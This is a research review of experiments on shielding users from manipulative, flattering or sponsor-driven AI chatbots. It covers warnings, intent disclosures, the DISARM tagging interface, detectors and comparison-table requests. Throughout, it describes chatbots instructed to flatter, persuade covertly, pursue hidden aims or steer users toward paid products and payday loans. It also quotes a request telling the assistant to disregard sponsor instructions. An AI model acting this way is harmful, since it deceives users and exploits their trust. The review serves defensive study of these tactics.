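To make personalised coaching tools safer, researchers most often propose telling users to think over the AI's advice before acting on it. Fang and colleagues cautioned participants using their cloned-voice system against "blindly taking action". *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being*, on chatbots modelled on their own users, suggests making the chatbot's purpose clear from the start and raises the concern that people will begin to attribute their decisions to it. *Future You* (2024), in which people talk to an AI version of their older selves, lists over-reliance in decision-making as a possible misuse and calls for more research. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching people what AI systems can and can't do.

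Other developers use an *identity label*, a notice saying only that the user is dealing with an AI or with AI-generated content. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a small app for each participant who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. Their software rejected any app without an AI disclosure. They acknowledged that such apps can nudge people "with the wrong motives", but their other checks looked for problems such as shaming language and talk of body weight, not commercial aims.

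Advice to check what an AI says mainly protects users against mistakes. If the tired mother's coach tells her that wine helps her sleep, she can look that up. If it recommends an evening course, she can check whether the course exists and what it costs, but not whether the coach has instructions to sell it.

### Reminders to verify

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a reminder of this kind on 400 Americans. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, about half of it bad by design, and answered again. For one group, all the advice ended with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", because the chatbot might not know the full context.

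On the logic questions, people without the reminder switched to the chatbot's answer 66 per cent of the time when it was right and 56 per cent when it was wrong, so they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. With the reminder, the figures were 71 and 44 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the ratio between the two rates improved significantly (p = 0.04). On the bean jars, the reminder made people move less towards the advice overall, but it didn't make them significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

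This is modest evidence in favour of the reminder, because it comes from one of several comparisons, with about 100 people per group. The researchers had also told participants not to consult outside sources, so they couldn't do what the reminder asked, and it could only prompt them to think harder. The experiment's two more elaborate safeguards, highlighting the model's least certain words and leaving out its final answer, did no better. Both made people reject more bad advice on the logic questions, but people also seemed to reject more good advice.

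The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. This seems to slightly understate the effect of the reminder, which improved people's decisions on one of the two tasks.

### Short lessons about AI

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen read a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of its errors. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

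Students who had read the lesson accepted 49 per cent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56 per cent in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. But they also rejected 37 per cent of the correct suggestions, compared with 19 per cent in the other group, a statistically significant difference. The lesson may have made students more suspicious of suggestions in general without helping them tell which ones were wrong.

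With so few students, the experiment could have missed a large benefit. The lesson may also have failed to teach its main point, because the students who read it did not feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than the others. Puppart and Aru note that in earlier experiments, a five-minute text and a short warning had both reduced over-reliance on AI advice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that another lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task.

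All these tasks had right answers that a careful person could work out. The mother's coach advises her about her own life, where wrong advice is harder to recognise.

### Warning people about flattery

Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng, who led the studies of warm and flattering chatbots described earlier, later worked with colleagues to test whether a warning helps people resist flattery (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026). They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives, such as excluding someone or interfering in another person's business, over eight turns with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

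All participants used the same chatbot, but what appeared above the chat differed. One group saw no banner. The second saw an identity label, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third saw a warning that the chatbot was an AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning, plus a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and wellbeing. The banners stayed on the screen throughout.

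The table gives the difference between each group and the group without a banner, as Cohen's d. A negative figure means a lower rating.

| Rating after the chat | Identity label | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
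| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| "I was in the right" | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The identity label had no statistically significant effect on any measured outcome. Both flattery warnings significantly reduced both kinds of trust in the chatbot, how objective it seemed and how inclined people were to use it again. But the warnings did not make people significantly less sure that they had been right, or more willing to apologise, improve the situation or change. They also had no detectable effect on how far people felt that the chatbot understood and cared for them.

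Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence. The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09, though only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant. The 95 per cent intervals for people's belief that they were right include reductions of up to about 0.20. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest meaningful effect, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit.

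But a large benefit is unlikely. In the earlier live chats by Cheng's team, the gap between supportive and challenging chatbots was about 1.0 point on the same seven-point scale. If such ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which is a guess, even a d of 0.20 would be only a third of a point. The new experiment had no balanced-chatbot group, so it can't show directly what share of the influence remained.

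### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

An *intent disclosure* is a notice of what the system is meant to make the user believe or do, and how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an intent disclosure with an identity label in July 2026, just before a European Union rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves took effect (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

The researchers recruited 1,500 British adults and assigned each person one of 60 policies, such as a flat tax rate. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and rated the policy again. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, to win participants' support with facts and evidence without mentioning this goal. They introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

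The control group saw an ordinary chat window. The identity-label group first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a notice that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message during the chat. The intent-disclosure group saw the same card with an added notice that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion without telling them it was trying to, and that it would argue for a particular position using facts and expert views. The card also quoted the instructions.

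Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group and by 13.1 points in the identity-label group. After the planned statistical adjustments, the difference was 0.06 points, and the data ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. This null result is much stronger than most in this field because the researchers had planned for one and recruited enough people to establish it.

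With the intent disclosure, support rose by only 6.3 points. After adjustment, the increase was 6.8 points smaller than with the identity label (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated increase was smaller for all 60 policies. Participants who saw the disclosure were more aware of the attempt to persuade them and reported arguing back more in their heads. They rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot as colder, but they weren't significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group after the two compulsory rounds, so they hadn't simply stopped engaging.

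These findings fit Friestad and Wright's model, but they don't prove that participants resisted because they recognised the persuasion attempt. The researchers measured arguing back only after the second rating. Some participants may also have changed their minds but been reluctant to admit it because they had just read that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

The disclosure combined several elements, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Much of the effect may have come from learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, since people dislike being deceived. A company that discloses its interest honestly would have no such instruction to reveal, so a label like "We earn money if you buy this course" might make people much less wary than the card did.

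The chatbot also kept half of its influence despite the disclosure. That isn't necessarily a failure, because the chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and people may have been right to be persuaded by some of its arguments.

### Why did some notices work and others fail?

Identity labels probably fail because they give people no new information. In the British experiment, 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30 per cent of the control group remembered a label they had never seen. Almost everyone in the identity-label group remembered the label, so they hadn't overlooked it. A label might matter more for a cloned voice on the telephone or a picture in a news feed, where people may not know AI is involved.

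New information isn't always enough, though. People must have taken something from the flattery warnings, because the warnings lowered their trust, but they remained about as sure that they were right.

One possible reason is that the flattery warnings were too vague. Participants read that the chatbot "may" agree with them, but it had instructions to take their side throughout. The British participants, by contrast, learned exactly what their chatbot was meant to do. If so, a warning about AI in general lets people assume that the problem does not affect them. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that people readily accept that others fall for flattery but doubt that they do so themselves.

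A third study casts doubt on this explanation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), chatbots argued about politics with 3,208 Americans in two experiments, usually against the position the person already held. Some participants first read a general warning that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also learned which position their chatbot was instructed to promote.

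In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 3.2 points, and the warning that named the chatbot's aim reduced it by 3.5. The difference was not significant, but each estimate had a margin of error of more than three points, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the specific warning. Across both experiments, the researchers estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent, but that figure is an average of percentages. In points, warnings reduced an average shift of 8.4 by about 2.1, or roughly a quarter, though the average shift is very uncertain.

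Even on the lower estimate, a few general sentences helped people resist. Their trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly. The result was nearly the reverse in the flattery experiment, where the warnings reduced trust in the chatbot but had no detectable effect on its influence.

The warnings that worked also alerted people to a possible persuader. The flattery warning described a tendency of the software, as if it were a technical fault and nobody behind it wanted anything from the user. People are used to discounting what salesmen and politicians tell them, but they may have no similar habit for a machine that tends to agree with them.

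Warnings may also protect users less when a chatbot is discussing their own behaviour than when it is discussing politics. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's case for a flat tax can keep their old opinion, but if they distrust its praise for how they treated a friend, they have to look for reasons they might have been wrong, and most people would rather not find any. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, and that a warning doesn't change this feeling. They cite research on human flatterers which found that insincere praise influences people even when they recognise it as insincere.

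The subject of the conversation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings failed to reduce the overconfidence that flattering chatbots produced in political discussions, which suggests that flattery is the difficulty, whatever the topic. But in the British experiment, the disclosure's effect on arguing back did not vary significantly with people's initial support for the policy. If people resisted only chatbots that contradicted them, the disclosure should have had less effect on those who already agreed.

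Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the flattery experiment with a more direct notice: "This chatbot has been instructed to take your side, whatever you did." If people became less sure they were right, the original warning was probably too vague. Otherwise, the problem more likely lies in flattery itself or in how people judge their own conduct.

### From politics to shopping

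Covert marketing differs from both kinds of experiment. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's aim, people could rely on their earlier view of a public policy. A shopper comparing unfamiliar products has no earlier view and may have only the chatbot's descriptions to judge by. This could explain why the warning and "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues left most of the chatbot's influence in place, even though shoppers had learned about a specific commercial aim.

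The coach's third reply about the mother's bad night combines the difficult features of these experiments. It uses what she has said about who she wants to be, and it recommends a course she knows nothing about. A notice that the company earns money from the course would give her a reason to compare it with others, but it might do little to change her sense that the coach understands her.

Wei and colleagues found a similar problem with bodily data. When they told people that a chatbot was using their heart rate, people rated the chatbot lower, but their opinions shifted about as much as before. The researchers point out that people can learn about a tactic from such a notice without learning when the system uses it or how it changes a particular reply. A notice that a coach "adapts to your mood" would have the same weakness, because the mother couldn't tell which sentences her mood had changed.

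### When warnings make people reject good advice

A warning that makes people resist everything a chatbot recommends protects them from bad influence but also blocks good influence. The Estonian students, for example, rejected correct answers. Suppose a warning halves the number of people who follow a coach's advice, whatever its quality. If 40 out of 100 users would have followed a bad recommendation and 60 a good one, the warning saves 20 from a mistake when the advice is bad and deprives 30 of a benefit when it is good. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how common bad advice is and how much harm it does.

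Neither political experiment tested whether warnings make people more discerning. Orchinik and Rand call for research on this, and on whether their warning also weakens persuasion that benefits people. For example, the chatbot that encouraged people to get screened for bowel cancer had instructions to change their intentions. A card like the British one would therefore have been accurate, but it might have led fewer people to plan a test that could save their lives.

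Honest notices may also hurt the company behind a chatbot. In the British experiment, people who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The identity label had no such effect, so a company that is free to choose its own notice has a good reason to prefer that label. People who read the flattery warnings were also less inclined to use the chatbot again.

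### Would people stop noticing?

Each of these experiments showed people a warning in a single session, but users of an AI coach might see the same banner every day for a year. People learn to ignore an alarm that keeps sounding when nothing is wrong, which is known as alarm fatigue. Bo and colleagues expect this to happen with a fixed disclaimer, so they think such disclaimers may work best for new users or for chatbots that people use occasionally. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect of their disclosure may weaken with repetition, but neither team tested this.

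Suppose a coach sends the mother ten messages a day, or 3,650 in a year, and 12 of them promote a paid course. A permanent banner about commercial interests would appear with about 300 ordinary messages for every promotional one. She would probably have stopped reading it by the time it mattered. Bo and colleagues suggest showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely. The equivalent for marketing would be to attach the notice to the recommendation. A company can do that easily if it knows which messages are promotional, but not if its model has learned to favour the company's products without anyone intending it.

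A notice shown before the conversation could also work differently from one shown beside the recommendation. The earlier notice gives people time to prepare counterarguments, but they may already be interested in the product by the time they see the later one. None of these experiments compared the two.

### False reassurance

Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings "may offer a false sense of protection". Lawmakers and companies might consider the problem solved once every chatbot carries a label. Proposals in American states already rely on such labels, and the EU's rule requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. Judging by the British experiment, a persuasive chatbot could comply fully with such rules without losing any of its influence.

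A warning or lesson could also make users feel immune and check less carefully, although the experiments above did not find this directly. A study summarised in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* found that people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had performed, and that those who knew more about AI overestimated by more. This doesn't show that learning about AI caused the overconfidence, but it suggests that knowing how chatbots work does not by itself make people good judges of their own decisions.

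A false notice is the most direct kind of false reassurance. In the experiments, researchers who knew the chatbot's exact instructions wrote the disclosures. In a commercial app, the company that profits from a hidden aim would write them. It could describe its coach as "here to support your sleep goals", which would be true but omit the sales target, or it could claim to have no commercial interest. Such a claim might do more harm than silence, because a user who has learned to look for disclosures would take it as evidence that the advice was impartial. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that intent disclosures should be legally binding and open to outside audit.

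## Can users be helped to spot manipulation during a conversation?

A notice at the start of a conversation can make users wary, but it can't show them which sentences to doubt. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested DISARM, an interface that marks manipulative replies as they appear. They adapted their chatbot from the PUPPET study and kept only its harmful hidden aims. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards risky decisions.

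### How DISARM works

The first three replies look like those of an ordinary chatbot. After the third, a notice in the middle of the screen warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and identifies the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. Tags also appear on any earlier replies that used a manipulative tactic, so users can see that the manipulation began while the conversation still felt normal. After a short tutorial, users decide when to look closer.

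From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply shows the kind of pressure. Clicking the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it may affect the reader, and the hidden aim it may serve. Other replies with the same kind of pressure stay bright while the rest dim, which makes a pattern easier to see. A summary in the corner keeps a running count of tactics and hidden aims, and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

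Suppose the tired mother's coach writes, "The calm mother you described wouldn't leave it another night." The tag might read "emotional". If she clicked on it, she might see the last few words highlighted, with a note that they create false urgency and may be meant to get her to spend money.

An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat. Twelve people who tried it said in interviews that they rarely used the panel and felt overwhelmed by it, so the researchers replaced it with the summary. Some of them had also recognised the manipulation without help, so the researchers made the chatbot's manipulation subtler for the main experiment.

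### What the interface changed

In the main experiment, researchers randomly assigned 488 American adults to chat with or without DISARM. They used the eight statements on which people's beliefs had moved most in the PUPPET study. Participants chose from the statements they agreed with least and felt least sure about, then sent the chatbot seven to ten messages.

People's beliefs shifted towards the hidden aim by an average of 15.3 points out of 100 without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78 per cent. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3), or about d = 0.5. The proportional reduction was larger than in the British experiment, where about half of the influence remained after the intent disclosure, but the two studies used different topics and chatbots.

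The difference of 12 points is more reliable than the figure of 78 per cent. Because participants chose from the statements they had rated lowest, some ratings would probably have risen the second time even without a chatbot. The DISARM experiment had no group with an honest chatbot, which would have helped to measure this rise. If it accounted for 3 points in each group, DISARM removed nearly all of the chatbot's influence. But as in the British experiment, some people may have been reluctant to admit they had changed their minds.

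People who used DISARM also rated the chatbot and its advice lower. The table shows the average ratings, on a seven-point scale, that participants gave before the researchers revealed the hidden aim.

| Statement | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| The chatbot was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| The chatbot was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
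| The advice was helpful | 4.74 | 3.70 |
| I plan to act on at least some of it | 4.24 | 3.23 |

Users' plans to act on the chatbot's advice fell by about a point, while their ratings of its ethics and intentions fell further. The smaller drop isn't necessarily a failure, since some of the advice may have been harmless. Unlike the flattery warnings, DISARM clearly reduced the chatbot's influence as well as users' trust in it.

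The researchers then told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do. Among people who had chatted without DISARM, planned action fell from 4.24 to 3.63, still higher than the 3.23 DISARM users had reported before the explanation. Learning about manipulation afterwards may therefore be less useful than learning about it during the conversation.

### How people pushed back

Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from DISARM users into 16 kinds of response. In about 40 per cent of messages, users simply carried on with the conversation. In 28 per cent they disputed the advice, for example by questioning its logic or saying it didn't suit their circumstances. In 24 per cent they tried to redirect the chatbot by asking for specifics, requesting other options or setting limits, as in "could you stop pushing the paid apps". About 7 per cent expressed a feeling such as disbelief, and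 fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives.

The first figure makes people look more passive than they were, because it includes messages they sent before the notice appeared. The researchers didn't classify messages from the group without DISARM, so we can't tell how much of the resistance the interface caused.

People who more often carried on without resisting moved further towards the chatbot's hidden aim (r = 0.28, a modest correlation). Resisting may have protected the others, or people who were hard to persuade may have resisted more. The chatbot was also instructed to back off when someone resisted. A commercial sales chatbot might persist, so resisting it could be less effective.

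The researchers worry that such an interface could make people feel safe talking to a manipulative chatbot when leaving would be wiser. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether the tags would have led them to leave.

### Detecting manipulation from the text alone

DISARM didn't have to detect manipulation because the researchers gave the interface the chatbot's plan. Before each reply, the chatbot chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim. A company that wants to deceive its customers is unlikely to provide such a plan, so a version for real use would have to detect manipulation from the text.

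The researchers tried to help users spot manipulation during a conversation, but gave up. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled the same ones. They measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The two humans agreed only moderately, with kappas from 0.352 to 0.486. The model's agreement with them ranged from 0.010 to 0.106. If each rater flags half of the replies, a kappa of 0.1 means they agree on 55 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

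The experiment therefore shows what people might gain from a detector with full access to the chatbot's plan. The disagreement between the humans also raises a question about the tags, since even experts may not see a tactic in a reply when the chatbot planned to use one. Part of DISARM's effect might come from the constant reminder to be suspicious, regardless of which replies are tagged. Putting tags on random replies for a third group would test this.

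Language models can label some features of conversations fairly well. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a model's agreement with the majority of human raters reached a kappa of 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the humans. But that study covered features other than manipulation, such as suicidal thoughts, which users often state in words. Manipulation can depend on facts outside the conversation. If a coach says "An evening course would suit you", no detector could determine from that sentence alone whether it is honest advice or covert marketing.

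Earlier studies also found detection difficult. In *MentalManip* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 73 of 184 harmless dialogues and missed 127 of 399 manipulative ones. Naming the method of manipulation is even harder. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports scores between 0.03 and 0.16 out of 1 for recognising four methods, including denial and evasion, on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. *ChatbotManip* (Contro and Deol, 2025) found that small, specially trained models could match Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that neither was reliable enough for real use. Today's models may do better, but if human experts disagree, models would still lack an agreed standard to learn from.

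Detectors are much better at finding advertisements. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) had language models insert ads into ordinary chatbot replies, some openly and some as subtly as possible. Their best detector found about 99 per cent of the covert ads written by newer models and wrongly flagged only around 10 of 4,316 clean replies. The simplest detectors, which would run easily on a phone or laptop, did far worse. One found 91 per cent of the ads in the original test but only 43 per cent of the newer covert ones.

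An inserted ad usually adds text that names a product, which a detector can look for. The e-book chatbots also promoted some titles by describing others flatly or adding caveats to them. A detector trained on inserted ads might miss that. It also couldn't detect whether anyone had paid for a recommendation.

### A warning dog

A detector may be useful even if it makes mistakes. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) placed an animated dog beside a chat window. The dog barked when a separate language model, reading only the text, detected one of five patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand. A message then named the suspected pattern and invited the user to think again.

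In one study, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer ten of their decisions. In one case, it praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its neighbour. Participants without any help followed 71.7 per cent of the steered suggestions, and 50 per cent of them chose the worse hotel. Those who saw warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7 per cent of the suggestions, and 13 per cent chose the worse hotel.

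Another group had to type a response to each warning before continuing. They followed 63.0 per cent of the suggestions. This rate did not differ significantly from that of either other group. The researchers had expected this version to work best. They suggest that writing a response may use up attention that people need to judge the advice, but they didn't test this.

The size of these effects is uncertain because each group had only 30 people. Participants also didn't have to pay for the hotel. The manipulation was easier to detect than in the DISARM experiment because the chatbot had precise instructions, such as giving one hotel a warm description and the other a single plain sentence. Two researchers checked a sample of replies and agreed well about which were manipulative (kappa = 0.78).

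The warnings didn't make people better at reporting manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one, and people who saw warnings didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that people can resist manipulation without consciously recognising it. But the warnings may instead have made people less willing to accept any suggestion. The chatbot also offered choices it wasn't trying to steer, but the researchers' measure of compliance left these out. Comparing people's answers to both kinds of choice would help to test this explanation.

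### False alarms and general distrust

In the group with dismissible warnings, the detector missed about 1.3 of the 10 planned manipulations per person and raised about 4 alarms on the other 18 replies. Human coders found manipulation in only about 2 per cent of those replies, so most of these alarms were false. Across all replies, roughly one alarm in three was false, even though the experiment contained far more manipulation than most conversations probably do.

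The problem would be much worse if manipulation were rare. In the earlier example, the mother's coach sends her 3,650 messages a year, of which 12 promote a paid course. With the same error rates, the dog would bark at about 10 of those 12 messages and at about 820 of the others. She would soon ignore it or switch it off. At the error rate of the best ad detector, she would get only about eight false alarms a year, so a tool that looks only for product promotion might be more practical than one that looks for every kind of manipulation.

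Frequent warnings could also make people distrust honest assistants. In the DISARM experiment, the belief that AI assistants generally have their users' interests at heart fell from 4.61 to 4.18 out of 7 among people with the interface, but barely changed among those without it. Three other measures of trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. All participants gave their second ratings after being told about the deception, so some of the fall came from learning about it.

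A brief warning seems to do less damage. Orchinik and Rand estimate that their warning lowered trust in generative AI by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. But asking people how much they trust AI doesn't show whether they can still recognise good advice. A better test would add the tags to conversations with an honest chatbot, include the false alarms a real detector would make, and count how often people reject recommendations that would have helped them.

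A detector would also have to read every message, including what the mother says about her children. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that the detector should run on the user's device and that outsiders should audit it, because a dishonest operator could use the warnings to steer people or find out who is easiest to manipulate.

### Asking for a comparison table

Users can also change what they ask for, without needing a detector. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tested this on 12 language models, ten with downloadable weights and two older ones from OpenAI. They repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a travel assistant has instructions to favour certain airlines. The assistant sees a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and a similar one for $500 to $700, and must recommend one.

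The researchers then added one of four short requests to the user's message. The table shows the percentage of replies that recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1 | 16.5 |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4 | 6.5 |
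| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The user's request for a table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations, although one small model still made them in 8 per cent of replies. This request also worked better than changing the operator's instructions. Telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer's interests reduced its rate of sponsored recommendations from 45 to 26 per cent, while the user's request reduced it to zero.

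The paper's title overstates the table's role, because the request also told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone brought the rate down to 2.4 per cent in the downloadable models. The researchers didn't test the table without that instruction, so we don't know how much the table contributed.

The method may also work less well for products that are harder to compare. The assistant already had the two flights and their prices. A coach comparing sleep courses could leave out the free ones or fill the table with selective comments, and the cheapest course may not be the best. The mother could ask for the same facts about each course, such as its price, length and evidence of benefit, and check them elsewhere. A table would at least make it harder for the coach to praise one course at length and dismiss another in a few words.

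Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In another test, a user described financial distress to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 replies, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers argue that people in urgent need of money cannot compare offers, so the model's safety training has to protect them.

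They didn't try the table request in this test, so they support the exception with an argument rather than a measured failure. Their software also counted any reply that mentioned a lender or a payday loan, even if the reply advised against it. They checked 30 replies and put the overcount below 2 per cent, but a sample of 30 is too small to rule out an error rate of nearly 10 per cent. Even so, the models clearly mentioned these loans very often. A neutral table of lenders could still harm someone who shouldn't take out such a loan.

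All of this depends on the user thinking to ask for a comparison. Someone who already suspects a sales pitch is likely to do so anyway, while the mother may see no reason to question a coach that seems to care about her.

### Practising beforehand

*Inoculation* trains people to resist persuasion by having them practise on weakened examples beforehand. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. People first realise that someone could mislead them, then work out how to answer a mild version of a misleading argument. In theory, this prepares them for stronger versions.

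For example, before the mother starts using her coach, an exercise could show her the invented line "A truly committed parent would sign up tonight." She would identify the appeal to guilt and the false urgency, and explain why waiting a day would do no harm. In a more active exercise, she would write a manipulative message herself.

Most of the evidence comes from research on misinformation, where teaching people to spot manipulation is called *prebunking*. Komissarov describes a YouTube experiment in which 90-second video advertisements about manipulation techniques reached about 5.4 million users. Those who watched became better at identifying such techniques. In the game Bad News, players learn the techniques by producing misinformation themselves.

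Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which inoculation helped people distinguish reliable from unreliable information without making them generally distrustful. But they also cite five studies in which training against emotional manipulation helped people recognise it, yet helped them judge what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

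Komissarov proposes similar training for AI, a course in which students encounter flattery and confident errors and learn from being fooled. Komissarov calls this application untested, offers only informal observations from teaching, and argues that explanations can't replace the experience of being fooled. Orchinik and Rand's results suggest this last claim is too strong, since a few written sentences reduced political persuasion without any practice.

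The watchdog experiment includes a small direct test on AI manipulation. Two of its groups received no live warnings but read a briefing on the five patterns before they began. One of these groups also wrote an example of a manipulative message, as in an active inoculation exercise. Participants followed 60.0 per cent of the steered suggestions after the briefing alone and 59.3 per cent after the briefing and exercise, compared with 71.7 per cent without help. Neither group differed significantly from the group without help after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073 for both).

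Compliance fell by about 12 points in both groups, so the briefing may well have worked, but a larger trial would have to confirm this. The writing exercise made no visible difference. Participants encountered the manipulation within minutes of the training, so the experiment can't show whether it would still help the mother after months with her coach. Practice on guilt trips and flattery might not prepare her for a comparison of sleep courses in which every sentence is true.

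## What can developers and lawmakers change in the systems themselves?

Warnings, detectors and comparison tables all rely on the user to act. The tired mother would have to read the banner, check the tag or ask for the table late in the evening, when she is least likely to bother. Developers could instead give the coach less reason to manipulate her and less information to do it with, and lawmakers could require them to. Researchers have tested few of these measures directly, so much of the evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

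### Keeping paid promotion out of the advice

An AI coach can't favour a product for money if it has no information about which products pay. A developer could keep commissions and sales targets in a separate system that the language model can't read. The model would compare courses by price, length and evidence of benefit. The app would then add any advertisement outside the reply and label it. OpenAI says it separates ChatGPT's ads from its answers in this way.

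The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues indirectly supports separation, because most of the steering came from the instructions to persuade, which separation would remove.

Separation would help less with a company that sells only its own course, because the model would recognise the company's name without seeing any sales data. The developer would also have to keep purchases out of the training signal, because a model rewarded whenever someone buys can learn to sell without being told to.

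### Limits on emotional and health data

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, compares manipulative AI to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house, turns the heating on or off, and measures again until the house reaches the target. Here the house is a person and the target is a sponsor's goal, such as a purchase. The system tries to influence the person, detects their reaction from their words, face or pulse, adjusts its tactics and tries again.

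Rosenberg wants regulators to ban AI systems from using such feedback loops to become more persuasive. He also proposes limits on tracking and using emotional data, and a ban on keeping records of people's behaviour. These proposals concern smart glasses more than coaching apps, and Rosenberg doesn't report a test of any of them.

A good coach follows the same loop, suggesting an earlier bedtime, noticing that the mother sounds discouraged, and trying a smaller step. The difference is whose goal the loop serves, so a workable rule would restrict what companies may use the data for. The app could use her mood to adjust its advice, but not to choose what to sell her. The part of the app that selects offers would receive only "sleep course, under $50" and nothing about her shame, her heart rate or her worst time of day.

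A developer could use pairs of invented users to test whether an AI coach's selling is influenced by emotional data. Both users would make the same request on the same budget, but only one would have told the coach that she is ashamed of her mornings. If the offers, prices or timing consistently differed between the two, the emotional data would be affecting the selling. The developer could run thousands of these pairs without reading real users' conversations.

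How much limits on data would protect people depends on how much the data help a seller. Personality profiles added little in the PUPPET study. Wei and colleagues found a larger advantage for bodily signals, but their sample was very small. Limits on data may therefore protect privacy more than they protect people's decisions, at least when the data are questionnaire answers.

Rosenberg would also ban AI characters that copy a user's face, voice or mannerisms, since people tend to trust what resembles them. That would outlaw the cloned "ideal self" voice even for people who ask for it. A narrower rule could allow the voice in exercises the user has chosen and forbid it in anything that promotes a product.

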